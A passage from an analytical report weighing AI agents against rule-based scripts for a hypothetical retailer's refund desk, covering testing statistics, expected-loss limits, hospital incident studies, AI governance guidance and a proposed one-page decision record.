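(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

In this formula, M is the number of different requests, N is the number of runs per request, and ρ is the agent's chance of success on a particular request. τ² is the variance of ρ between requests, and E is an average over requests. More runs per request reduce only the second term. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time and always fails on the same requests, 400 runs give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points when each run uses a different request, but 2.2 points when 40 requests are run ten times each.

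The retailer should therefore spend most of its testing budget on different requests, and repeat a smaller number to find out how much the agent's results vary. It should run some repeats later, since conditions can change. When Schulz and colleagues tested an agent and a script in two rounds a week apart, the agent's accuracy changed by 3.5 points and the script's by 0.4 points.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends deciding, before anyone sees the data, what result would be good enough. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch the agent can lower the standard to fit the result.

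The retailer can learn little about the $2 million event from testing. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 150 years without such an event to establish from experience alone that its probability is below 2% a year.

### What the expected loss leaves out

With the agent, the retailer would lose about $20,000 in 98 years out of 100 and more than $2 million in the other two, so the expected loss of $60,000 is an average that no single year would match. Over ten years, the chance of at least one loss of more than $2 million is 18%. With the script, a normal year costs about $17,100 and a year with the bug about $98,900. A company with $1 million in the bank could survive the script's worst year but not the agent's.

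Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same. They described risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. An analyst can turn the list into a curve that shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The retailer could draw this curve from the figures above, and should show the worst year beside the average.

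The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The expected loss is $2,125 whether the script's 42 or so errors a year on covered cases affect 42 unconnected customers or only people who live on islands with slow deliveries. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 300 of the 6,000 clean test cases came from islands, the retailer has shown only that the error rate there is below about 1%.

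The formula also doesn't count harm from a program that works as intended, because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure. Robodebt's software carried out the averaging that officials wanted, so an analyst who counted only departures from the specification would have found almost no loss. The retailer should count a refund as wrong if the customer deserved a different result, even if the script followed its rules.

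Some harm is irreversible. Suppose customers return ten dangerous products a year, two of them overlook the form's question about danger, and each missed report has a 1% chance of leading to an injury that costs $1 million. This would add $20,000 to the script's expected loss, more than doubling it. An agent might notice the danger in an email, or it might miss it too. Putting a price on the injury also suggests that enough savings elsewhere could make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall score and impose a hard constraint that safety must not worsen, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. A retailer could require any system to pass a test with planted reports of danger before comparing costs.

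The retailer may also have missed some kinds of failure. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of a nuclear safety study who worried less about the accidents on its list than about those nobody had thought of. They suggest adding an "other" category with its own probability. They also point out that every alternative has an incomplete list, so incompleteness alone can't count against one option. But some lists may miss more than others. An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned, so it seems reasonable to give it a larger allowance for unforeseen failures than the replacement.

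Testing can help estimate that allowance. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method that estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 2,000 test emails reveal five types of failure that occur only once, the chance that the next email reveals a new type is about 5 / 2,000, or 0.25%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit for this chance that stays valid however often testers check it. Testers can therefore stop once the limit is low enough without making it less reliable.

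The limit applies to the probability of a new type of failure, not its cost. It also assumes that the test requests resemble those the system will receive, or differ from them in a known way, but fraudsters change their methods once they learn what works.

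## Why organisations go straight to policies, training and human approval

A retailer can compare an agent with a script only if somebody proposes the script. Many organisations seem to start the discussion further down the hierarchy of controls, with a policy, a training course or a person who approves each action. Hospitals provide the best evidence of this habit, because they investigate serious accidents and record what they plan to change. There is less evidence about AI, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents or advice about them.

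### Corrective actions in hospitals

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, graded the recommendations from 300 investigations at 56 Australian health services. They used a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that resembles the hierarchy of controls. Strong actions depend little on changing what people do, such as altering the electronic records so that only fairly senior doctors can authorise a change to the criteria for an emergency call. Medium actions mostly revise policies and working practices. Weak actions, such as asking a department to share the lessons of an accident, rely on people to behave differently.

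*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the same scale to 4,579 recommendations from ten earlier studies. The scale fitted 3,262 of them, and about half of the rest were too vague to grade.

| | Bowditch and colleagues | Lea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grades given | 1,314 | 3,262 |
| Strong | 6% | 7% |
| Medium | 51% | 28% |
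| Weak | 43% | 65% |
| Training and education (part of the weak share) | 16% | 39% |

The split between medium and weak depends partly on how researchers grade policies. Lea and colleagues, for example, counted a new policy as weak and an improved one as medium. The share graded strong is low in both studies, and Bowditch and colleagues note that it is usually between 3% and 8% in other research.

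Even the strong category is lenient about what it includes. Of the 223 strong recommendations that Lea and colleagues found, 44 were for leaders to get more involved. Only 16 were engineering controls that force the safe action, and 14 simplified a process, the closest thing on the scale to elimination. Double checks count as weak on the scale, and a clerk who approves an agent's payments is doing something very similar.

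*Our first review*, an evaluation of accident investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had communicated unclearly. The investigators recommended discussing the case at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, without explaining what had been unclear. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* also found that most proposals were weak, vague or lacking specific actions.

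The Australian hospitals chose weak actions even for incidents in the highest category of harm. They may, however, have already installed the easy engineering controls, leaving mostly human behaviour to work on. The grades also describe types of action, not results. Lea and colleagues found no comprehensive data on whether accidents recurred. In one of their studies, local managers said 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, but managers have an obvious reason to rate their own work favourably.

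### What lists of AI safeguards leave out

For AI, the nearest equivalent to these counts is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that reviewed what experts recommend. It collected 831 safeguards from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Safeguards | Share | Examples |
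|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing, auditing, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, risk registers, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Documentation, incident reports |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protecting the model from theft, filtering its outputs |
| None of these | 16 | 2% | Avoiding hype, building a safety culture |

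None of the 23 subcategories covers doing the task without AI. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of harm from developing, deploying or using AI, so choosing an ordinary program instead could qualify. The closest subcategories are safety decision frameworks (31 entries), which limit when a developer may build or release a model, and access management (23 entries), which includes bans on some high-stakes uses. Both can stop a use of AI, but neither includes looking for another way to do the task.

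The 12% is not the share of engineering controls, because some technical safeguards train the model to behave well, so the outcome still depends on the model, and some of the monitoring under operational process runs automatically. The list also differs from the hospitals' habits in having no separate subcategory for training staff to use AI. The one general training programme that Saeri and colleagues mention is among the 16 leftovers.

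Most of the 13 documents address companies that develop the most capable models, so the omission is understandable. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of mentions doesn't show how important a safeguard is or how many organisations use it. The count therefore shows only what advice a manager would find, and a retailer's manager would find very little about scripts.

Even writers who know the hierarchy well can leave out its first step, elimination. The list that Ziosi and colleagues base on Guide 51 starts with the training data and ends with the information that developers share with others, and it omits the decision whether to build a model at all. Their discussion of release decisions does mention halting a deployment or recalling a model, but as a response when the risk is still unacceptable after other measures, which makes elimination almost the last option instead of the first.

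Restrictions appear more often in accounts of what happens after a failure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tried to sort the responses in 9,705 news-based records of AI incidents into the MIT categories. They had to add four more, including one for corrective and restrictive actions and another for avoidance and denial. At least three quarters of the records they could classify contained a response from the added categories. However, some of those responses came from courts and regulators, and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the announced responses.

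Companies rarely explain what they changed after an AI incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 163 official responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Only five met the researchers' core definition of a response, and even those lacked the technical detail other companies would need to learn from them. Some organisations may well have replaced a failed AI system with a simple program without saying so publicly.

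### What companies do when they doubt an agent

Surveys show that companies are cautious about agents and mostly respond by supervising them. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% worried about agents' accuracy and security, and that most organisations limited how much agents could do alone.

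Fortune (2025) reports that in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or less important processes, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. The automation firm Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, sponsored the survey. Routine tasks are the easiest to script, so organisations that limit agents to them may be using agents where they need them least.

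Some engineers do move towards fixed automation. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 300 teams with agents in real use. Reliability was their biggest problem, and they responded by choosing simpler methods and workflows. In 68% of cases the agent took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. An engineer who moves half of an agent's decisions into code has partly replaced the agent, but will probably record the change as an ordinary improvement. Lists of safety measures may therefore make replacement look rarer than it is.

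#### VentureBeat's August survey

The technology news site VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents change live software after automated tests, without human review. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already allowed some such changes or were preparing to within a year. The July figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

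The samples were small. August had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with agents, and July had 108, according to a summary by Renascence. Even if everyone in the July group worked for an organisation with agents, the true fall could be anywhere from about 7 to 31 points because of sampling error alone.

The two groups were also made up of different volunteers. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but the share fell among those buyers too, from 88% to 61%. Plumb takes this as a sign of a real shift. It does rule out buying authority as the explanation, but the groups could easily have differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's own testing tools supposedly rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is hard to believe if the two groups came from comparable companies.

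Earlier results make the trend less clear. The share was about two thirds in a previous survey, according to an article in Machine Learning Times, so it seems to have risen before it fell. In July, companies whose agents had failed in front of customers were removing human review faster than others. Perhaps companies that use agents heavily have both more failures and more automation.

If the August fall is real, it suggests that companies with doubts about their agents keep or add approval steps. People often miss an agent's mistakes, so these steps may reassure the companies more than they protect them. The survey doesn't show whether any of them considered replacing the agent. VentureBeat asked which spending on reliability would grow most, and respondents chose between human review (30%), monitoring (26%), automated testing (21%), safety and policy tests (11%) and no increase (11%). The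 options didn't include replacing an agent with a script.

### Who can propose a replacement

One explanation is that safety staff arrive after someone else has chosen the technology. Hospital investigators face a similar constraint because the building, equipment and staffing are already in place when an accident happens. Lea and colleagues suggest that investigators may concentrate on what they think they can change. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that their recommendations would have any effect. They also cite other work in which organisations discouraged investigators from looking beyond their own health service.

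An AI safety team is in much the same position if it joins a project only when asked to approve a particular agent. It can add conditions, such as a training course or a clerk's approval, but another department chooses the product. This explanation is plausible, but few surveys cover when safety staff join a project. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how even AI developers decide to use a new model internally.

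An organisation may also have nobody whose job is to suggest doing without AI. The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models*, a second-hand account of VentureBeat's research from early 2026, reports that 43% of respondents had a central team in charge of AI governance, while 23% could not agree on who was in charge. Neither figure is about alternatives to AI. A central AI team might not consider such alternatives, because a task that runs on an ordinary script would no longer be its responsibility.

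Fewer people also have to agree to introduce an approval step. The head of the refund desk can add one alone, but would need the IT department and the warehouse manager to agree before refunds could go out automatically when a return is scanned.

The hospital studies suggest another cause, that people tend to fix whatever they have blamed. In the Australian reports, 47% of the contributing factors concerned people, such as a team's communication or a nurse's decision, and 32 of the 300 investigations found only factors of this kind. Suppose a clerk approves a false claim and the refund agent pays it. An investigator who concludes that the clerk failed to check the scan will probably recommend a reminder to check scans. One who asks why the agent could pay without a scan might recommend a limit in the payment system, or a script.

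Expertise seems to affect how many contributing factors an investigation finds. The Australian reports listed about three each, while specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and organisations) have found 15 or 16 in aviation incidents. However, Bowditch and colleagues did not test whether the reports that blamed people also had the weakest recommendations.

### Cost and speed

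NIOSH's point that redesign is cheapest at the start can be put in figures. Suppose setting up either the agent or the script would cost the retailer $40,000. Before it has bought anything, the two setup costs cancel out, and the script is the better choice because it costs about $12,000 a year less, counting running costs and expected losses. Once the agent is running, the retailer can't get its $40,000 back. The script now has to recover its own setup cost from the yearly saving, which takes

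$40,000 / $12,000 ≈ 3.3 years

A manager with a one-year budget would probably keep the agent and add a second approval. That could be reasonable at the time, but the retailer would be left with the worse system because nobody had compared the agent with rule-based automation earlier. Similarly, hospital managers can struggle to endorse recommendations when money is short.

Policies and training are also quick to introduce. In three of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed, hospitals had 30 to 60 days to complete an investigation. A hospital can write a procedure and hold a training session in that time, but it can't redesign a ward. Training and new policies together made up 59% of the recommendations that fitted the scale. The deadline can't fully explain this, because it applied only to the investigation, so a report finished on time could still recommend a slower change, such as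 a new type of pump.

A policy is also easy to show to an auditor. Lea and colleagues cite a study in which researchers observed hospital investigators trying to manage outside scrutiny and protect reputations. A signed policy or an attendance list helps with that even if nothing else changes. The retailer could show an auditor its approval records for the agent, while a decision not to buy an agent might leave no record. The study was of hospitals, and it is harder to find evidence that auditors influence companies' AI decisions in the same way.

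### Targets and sales

Managers may hesitate to replace an agent with a script if their own bosses want more agents. While a company counts agents, the replacement makes the team's results look worse. Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, told Fortune that in the first year "we were all about counting agents". She said the number had not given a true picture, and the company now looks at whole business processes (Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*).

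Salesforce similarly cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few, and its executive Andy White said that "we chased too much all at once". Lazzaro doesn't report what happened to the work of the other agents, so some of it may have gone to scripts or people, or been dropped. Fortune picked these companies because they ranked highly for their use of agents, so they are poor evidence of how common such targets are, but they do show that two enthusiastic companies tried having many agents and changed their minds.

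In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 74% of the leaders surveyed expected nearly half of their business processes to be redesigned or rebuilt around agents within four years. Only 16% said they were prepared, according to Lazzaro. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, so it benefits if readers feel behind. But if leaders do plan this way, their staff will start with the agent and look for processes to give it, instead of starting with a process and working out what that process requires.

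The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose its processes more carefully. Its managers looked for work that was high in volume, took a lot of manual effort and depended on data suited to agents. The first two criteria would apply equally well to a script. Only the third distinguishes agents from scripts, and it makes sense only if the company is looking for a use for agents.

Vendors probably reinforce this. A supplier can sell an agent with logs, tests and approval screens included, so the buyer gets the hazard and the lower-ranked controls together. The retailer would have to commission a script for its own refund policy. But vendors' interests vary. Workato sells automation that needn't involve an agent, and Salesforce now sells its customers a way to script their agents. Sales pressure may explain why so many managers hear about agents first, but it explains less well why they respond to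 doubts with approval steps, since a vendor would often prefer customers to let the agent work alone.

The best-supported explanations apply to both hospitals and other organisations: investigators have limited authority and little time, and they tend to focus on individuals. The explanations specific to AI, such as targets and sales, rest on a few interviews and on surveys from companies with a stake in the results.

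### When starting with people is reasonable

A company may have good reasons to begin at the bottom of the hierarchy, for example when nobody can write the rule yet. Freeport-McMoRan's invoices are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Its agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line in six months, and the company reports significant savings. If the price follows a formula, a model could extract the figures and ordinary code could calculate the price, but working out how to split the work this way takes time and experience with real invoices.

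New or fast-changing tasks present a similar problem. Suppose the retailer starts selling second-hand appliances. It has no old claims to write rules from or to estimate how many claims the rules would cover, and its policy may change every few weeks as it learns what goes wrong. Clerks can handle claims from the first day. If they record each decision and the reason for it, the retailer will have a few hundred cases after some months, and can then check whether two clerks agree on enough of them to justify a script.

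Policies can also cover the period before a better control is ready. If the retailer discovers on a Friday that its agent has been promising refunds too early, it can tell the clerks that afternoon to check every promise, and change the software the following week. Bowditch and colleagues accept that weak actions can be valuable alongside stronger ones. But a temporary check tends to become permanent unless someone has a deadline for replacing it.

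Lea and colleagues offer a more general defence from health care, where they say hospitals use such hierarchies with minimal empirical evidence and nobody agrees on how to judge a recommendation. They also found no evidence that the investigations and recommendations they reviewed had improved safety. This weakens the case for criticising a hospital merely because it chose training, but it doesn't support training either. The workplace injury studies remain better evidence on whether training works.

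"Starting with people" can mean that clerks decide the claims themselves, as with the second-hand appliances, or that they approve an agent's decisions. The first avoids the agent's hazards altogether, but the second keeps them and relies on the clerks to notice them. The lack of a written rule is a good reason to have clerks decide claims but a weaker one to have them approve an agent's decisions, because a clerk with no rule to check against will find it even harder to see that the agent is wrong. The retailer can't give this reason for its ordinary refunds, since it has had a written policy and thousands of past cases all along.

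## Writing the question into rules, purchasing and approval

A rule could make someone at the retailer consider a script even if nobody there would have proposed one. Several government bodies already tell organisations to ask whether they need AI at all. Nearly all of this is advice, and the closest binding rules either protect health and safety or apply only to public bodies.

### NIST's framework

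NIST, the US standards institute, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In MANAGE 2.1, the *AI RMF Core* asks organisations to consider the resources they would need to manage an AI system's risks, "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods".

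Managing tends to come late, when a team may already have spent months on its agent. But NIST also expects organisations to make a first go/no-go decision after mapping, and to use the mapping to help decide whether they need an AI solution.

A companion Playbook suggests ways to carry out each item. NIST's *Manage* chapter acknowledges that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and suggests giving risk teams the resources to consider non-automated methods, semi-automated methods, and "other procedural alternatives". The mapping chapter similarly gives semi-autonomous and mostly manual methods as examples. A script that runs by itself doesn't clearly fit any of these groups, so a manager could follow the advice closely and still compare the refund agent only with clerks.

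The Playbook also lists questions that organisations can answer in their records. The two under MANAGE 2.1 are about whether teams have enough power and resources, and how the organisation will involve users and other stakeholders. Neither covers which alternatives the organisation considered or why it rejected them.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) had asked for such a record in its comments on the framework's second draft. It wanted organisations to record every alternative they considered, the merits and flaws of each, and how they chose between them, and to keep doing so for as long as the system ran. It also wanted them to publish the conditions under which they would abandon a system, and it wanted NIST to include case studies in which an organisation abandons one.

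The ACLU quoted an earlier version of the Playbook, under which AI design should begin "after non-AI solutions are considered". The looser suggestion in the current version is to examine the trustworthiness of the design and consider non-AI solutions, which a team could do after designing its agent.

The ACLU argued, among other things, that a system that looks for fraud in public benefits might cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and still more in payments to people it wrongly refused. Doing without it could be cheaper even if the government paid out more in benefits. The ACLU also noted that a simple regression with a handful of variables can outperform more sophisticated AI on some large classes of tasks. That argument dates from 2022 and is weaker for today's agents, which do many jobs that a regression cannot do.

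Privacy advocates at EPIC also tried to make the framework more practical. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, Winters and Fergusson (2023) rewrote the suggestions on managing risk as instructions under seven headings. Decommissioning a system that is too risky has its own heading, but considering non-automated methods is part of a longer item about staff and resources. EPIC's article on mapping, also titled *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, goes further and describes NIST as recommending non-AI solutions wherever they are more trustworthy, although NIST only asks organisations to consider them.

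The revision could make the wording stronger or weaker. NIST says it will update the Playbook after it revises the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. Until the Playbook changes, organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, according to NIST.

### Guidance from cyber agencies and a bank supervisor

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, but they give this only one sentence, in the introduction. The best practices chapter has about ten pages on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents securely. No heading in the table of contents covers choosing something other than an agent.

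The agencies think agents, too, are suited to repetitive, low-risk work, so an organisation that followed the guidance would have to consider a script for many of the tasks it may give to an agent. The introduction includes no method for comparing the two.

It can also be hard to tell whether a task is low-risk. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker takes over a scheduling component from another supplier, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer that looked only at the task would probably have approved the first agent.

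CISA and its partners are firmer in their December 2025 guidance on industrial control. They tell operators to assess whether AI is more appropriate than other technologies, and to consider whether "an established capability" meets their needs before pursuing something more complex. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. Operators should also ask whether they can maintain an AI system and protect the extra hardware and software it needs.

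The agencies then illustrate the assessment with an invented company that wants to predict failures in an industrial generator. The company's problem is downtime and maintenance costs, but its stated goal is to "implement an AI-powered predictive maintenance solution" that gives 30 days' warning. The example includes data and security requirements and three targets, such as 25% less downtime, but has no entry for any other solution. The company could have compared the AI with a vibration sensor that sounds an alarm above a set level, or with more frequent servicing, and measured all three against the same targets.

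Later parts of the guidance advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, and to cover in their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators who follow this advice have to keep a working alternative anyway. They have therefore already paid for much of the replacement, and can ask whether the AI improves on it by enough to justify the additional risk. The refund desk is similar, because the retailer would need another way to pay refunds if it had to switch off its agent.

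The guidance on industrial control is voluntary, and the agencies state that it imposes no requirements.

Bank supervisors in the United States take a different approach. OCC (2026), a framework for examiners from the agency that supervises national banks, covers "super intelligence", the US government's term for "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of October 2026. The first of its six pillars is purpose, meaning the actions an agent is permitted to carry out. A bank considers these only after it has decided to use an agent.

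The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, the amount of control handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A retailer therefore shouldn't exempt its refund script from scrutiny just because the script contains no AI.

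### Binding rules

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, closely resembles the hierarchy of controls. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. This order is nearly the same as in Guide 51.

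The duty falls on the provider and covers the design of the AI system. It doesn't require a buyer to ask whether an ordinary program would do. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund desk isn't among the high-risk uses the Act lists, so neither date should affect the retailer.

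Engineering standards discourage learned components more directly, but only in safety functions. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the upper three of its four levels of required reliability. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Technologies in the first class can meet existing safety standards. Those in the second can't fully meet them, but developers can compensate with other measures. For the third, no adequate set of measures is known. A technical report contains no requirements, and a standard such as IEC 61508 binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires compliance.

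#### "Reasonably practicable"

Workplace law in Britain and Australia can require an employer to replace a hazard. Employers must protect people's health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". English judges explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a coal miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

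An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a measure when it costs less than the value of the harm it would prevent. The legal test also requires it when it costs somewhat more than that. The courts have set no fixed ratio between the two.

Suppose a factory relies on a camera and a vision model to stop a machine when someone walks in, as in Sadowski's example. A door switch would cost $3,000 and prevent injuries with an expected cost of $2,000. An accountant might reject the switch, but a court could well decide that the factory should have fitted it.

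Under Australia's model law, employers must consider cost last, after the size of the risk and the available ways to reduce it. Their duty also depends on what they ought to have known about those ways, so they can't escape it by not looking for an alternative.

Where it applies, the hierarchy in the model regulations differs slightly from NIOSH's because it doesn't rank substitution above engineering controls. If an employer can't reasonably eliminate a risk, it must use substitution, isolation, engineering controls or some combination of them before administrative controls, and then protective equipment. Giving these three options equal rank fits the injury research, which gave little reason to rank the upper levels against each other.

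New South Wales passed an amendment in 2026 about "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms and ordinary automation as well as AI. Employers have to make sure these systems don't endanger workers, for example through excessive workloads or unreasonable monitoring. The amendment doesn't require employers to compare AI with other software. If the retailer's script sent clerks more exceptions than they could handle, the law could apply to the script, as it could to an agent.

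These laws protect health and safety, so they don't cover a customer who wrongly loses the money they paid for a kettle. They are most likely to require a fixed program in place of a learned component when that component would control machinery or protect people from it.

#### Government purchasing

Public bodies have rules that address alternatives more directly. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, and the template has an entry for the alternatives they considered. In its assurance framework for AI projects, which it first piloted, the Australian government asks officials to outline non-AI alternatives. Both are government policies that do not bind a private retailer.

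Departments publish the British record when a tool is in use or on trial with the public, so an official can fill in the alternatives long after choosing the tool. This weakens the record as a way to influence decisions.

### A one-page record

The retailer can set a stricter rule that nobody may ask a supplier for a quote on an AI system until a one-page record exists. The rule should also require a record before anyone switches on an AI feature in software the retailer already owns. Otherwise, an agent that came with an update to the payment software would bypass the rule. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in.

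1. The person who wants the system describes the function without naming a technology. "Settle refund requests" leaves the choice open, whereas "introduce a refund agent" doesn't.
2. Someone from another team lists the alternatives, including at least one ordinary program, and tests the most promising on past cases.
3. That person records the program's coverage and the hazards that would remain.
4. A manager with authority over the whole process makes the decision and signs the record.
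5. The manager sets a date for review, along with the events that would bring it forward.

The finance department then checks that the record is older than the request for quotes before it releases any money. For the refund desk, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Refund desk |
|---|---|
| Function | Return the price of an item to the original card if the customer sent it back within 30 days of delivery. Pass on any report that a product is dangerous. |
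| Alternatives | **Clerks decide everything:** works now, but slow in January. **Pay on the warehouse scan alone:** rejected, because reports of danger would stop arriving. **Form and script:** tested on 400 past requests. **Agent with clerks' approval:** not tested, error rate assumed to be 1%. |
| Coverage | The written rule settled 340 of the 400 requests (85%, give or take 3.5 points). Clerks will take the rest. |
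| Remaining hazards | The warehouse scans the wrong parcel. A changed date format causes wrong refusals. A customer overlooks the question about danger, so the warehouse will test a sample of returned kettles. |
| Decision | Form and script, with clerks for exceptions. The script had the lower expected loss, but this depends on the assumptions about the agent. |
| Owner | The operations director, who is in charge of the refund desk, the warehouse and the payment system |
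| Review | 1 October 2027, before the holiday rush. Earlier if coverage stays below 75% for a month, the refusal rate doubles, the returns policy changes, or anyone connects new software to the payment system. |

A note that nobody has tested the agent is one of the most useful entries in the record. If agents improve, the reviewer in October will know which number to check first. The record also has to allow a decision in favour of an agent. A company that translates contracts might reach that decision in ten minutes, since no script could do the work.

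The last event in the review entry comes from the agencies' support-ticket scenario. The refund script could be safe by itself but become less safe when the retailer connects an agent that can fill in the script's form.

Before signing, the operations director could also hold what the ACLU calls a "premortem", in which the people involved imagine that the system has failed a year from now and explain why. The ACLU suggests pairing this with a plan for shutting the system down safely. For the refund script, the plan could be to switch off automatic payments, send every form to a clerk, and bring in two extra people who already know the policy.

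Following the OCC's reasoning, the retailer can ask for more detail when a system could do more harm. For a tool that helps staff word internal notes, the page might need to list only a function and an owner. The retailer should complete the full page for anything that can send money, delete records or contact customers, whether or not it contains a learned component.

If the retailer buys an agent, or any software that includes AI, it can put some of these conditions into the contract. CISA and its partners advise industrial operators to negotiate for explicit details of AI features and for the power to disable them. They also want suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large software company, but it can at least prefer a supplier that lets it turn the agent off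 and keep using the rest of the product.

### How the record turns into paperwork

The ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect a company that had invested in a tool to voluntarily follow the framework when deciding whether to seek profit from it. Writing the record before the purchase reduces this problem because the company has less money to lose. It doesn't remove the problem, because a manager may have promised the board an agent months earlier.

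The person completing the record then knows the expected answer. They can describe an implausible alternative, such as hiring 40 more clerks, and reject it. After a few months, teams may copy an earlier record and change the name of the task. Each system would still have a signed page, so anyone who only counts signatures would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can begin with the dates. If the retailer signed a contract on 3 March and the record dates from 10 March, the record can't have influenced the choice. Emails to suppliers may show that the retailer chose even earlier. The auditor can also check how the function is worded. If it includes the name of a product, as the goal in the generator example included "AI-powered", the retailer had probably made its choice before comparing the options.

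Next, the auditor can ask for the test cases. A team that tested a script against 400 requests can produce them, together with the two clerks' labels. The auditor can apply the written rule to 20 of the requests and see whether the results match. If nobody can find the cases, the 85% figure may be a guess.

The results of many records together can also reveal a problem. Suppose the retailer has 40 records and every one of them chose an agent. If each task independently had even a 10% chance of suiting a script better, an honest process would produce 40 agents in a row with a probability of

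0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. This isn't proof of bad faith. Teams may have dropped the agent as soon as they noticed that a script would do, without finishing the record. For this reason, the retailer should also keep records of agents it decided not to buy. Forty scripts in a row would deserve the same suspicion, particularly if some of the tasks involved reading long letters.

Reviews are the easiest part to neglect, since the system is running and nobody is waiting for a decision. The auditor can compare the events listed in the record with the system's logs. For example, if coverage fell to 62% in May and June and no review followed, the condition had no effect. The auditor should also check that the owner still works there and still has authority over the process, so that someone can act on a warning.

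Finally, the auditor can ask the owner what evidence would have changed the decision. Someone who took part in a real comparison can usually answer, for example that they would have kept the clerks if the rule had settled only half of the requests. The auditor can then look for records from anywhere in the company that show such evidence changing a decision.
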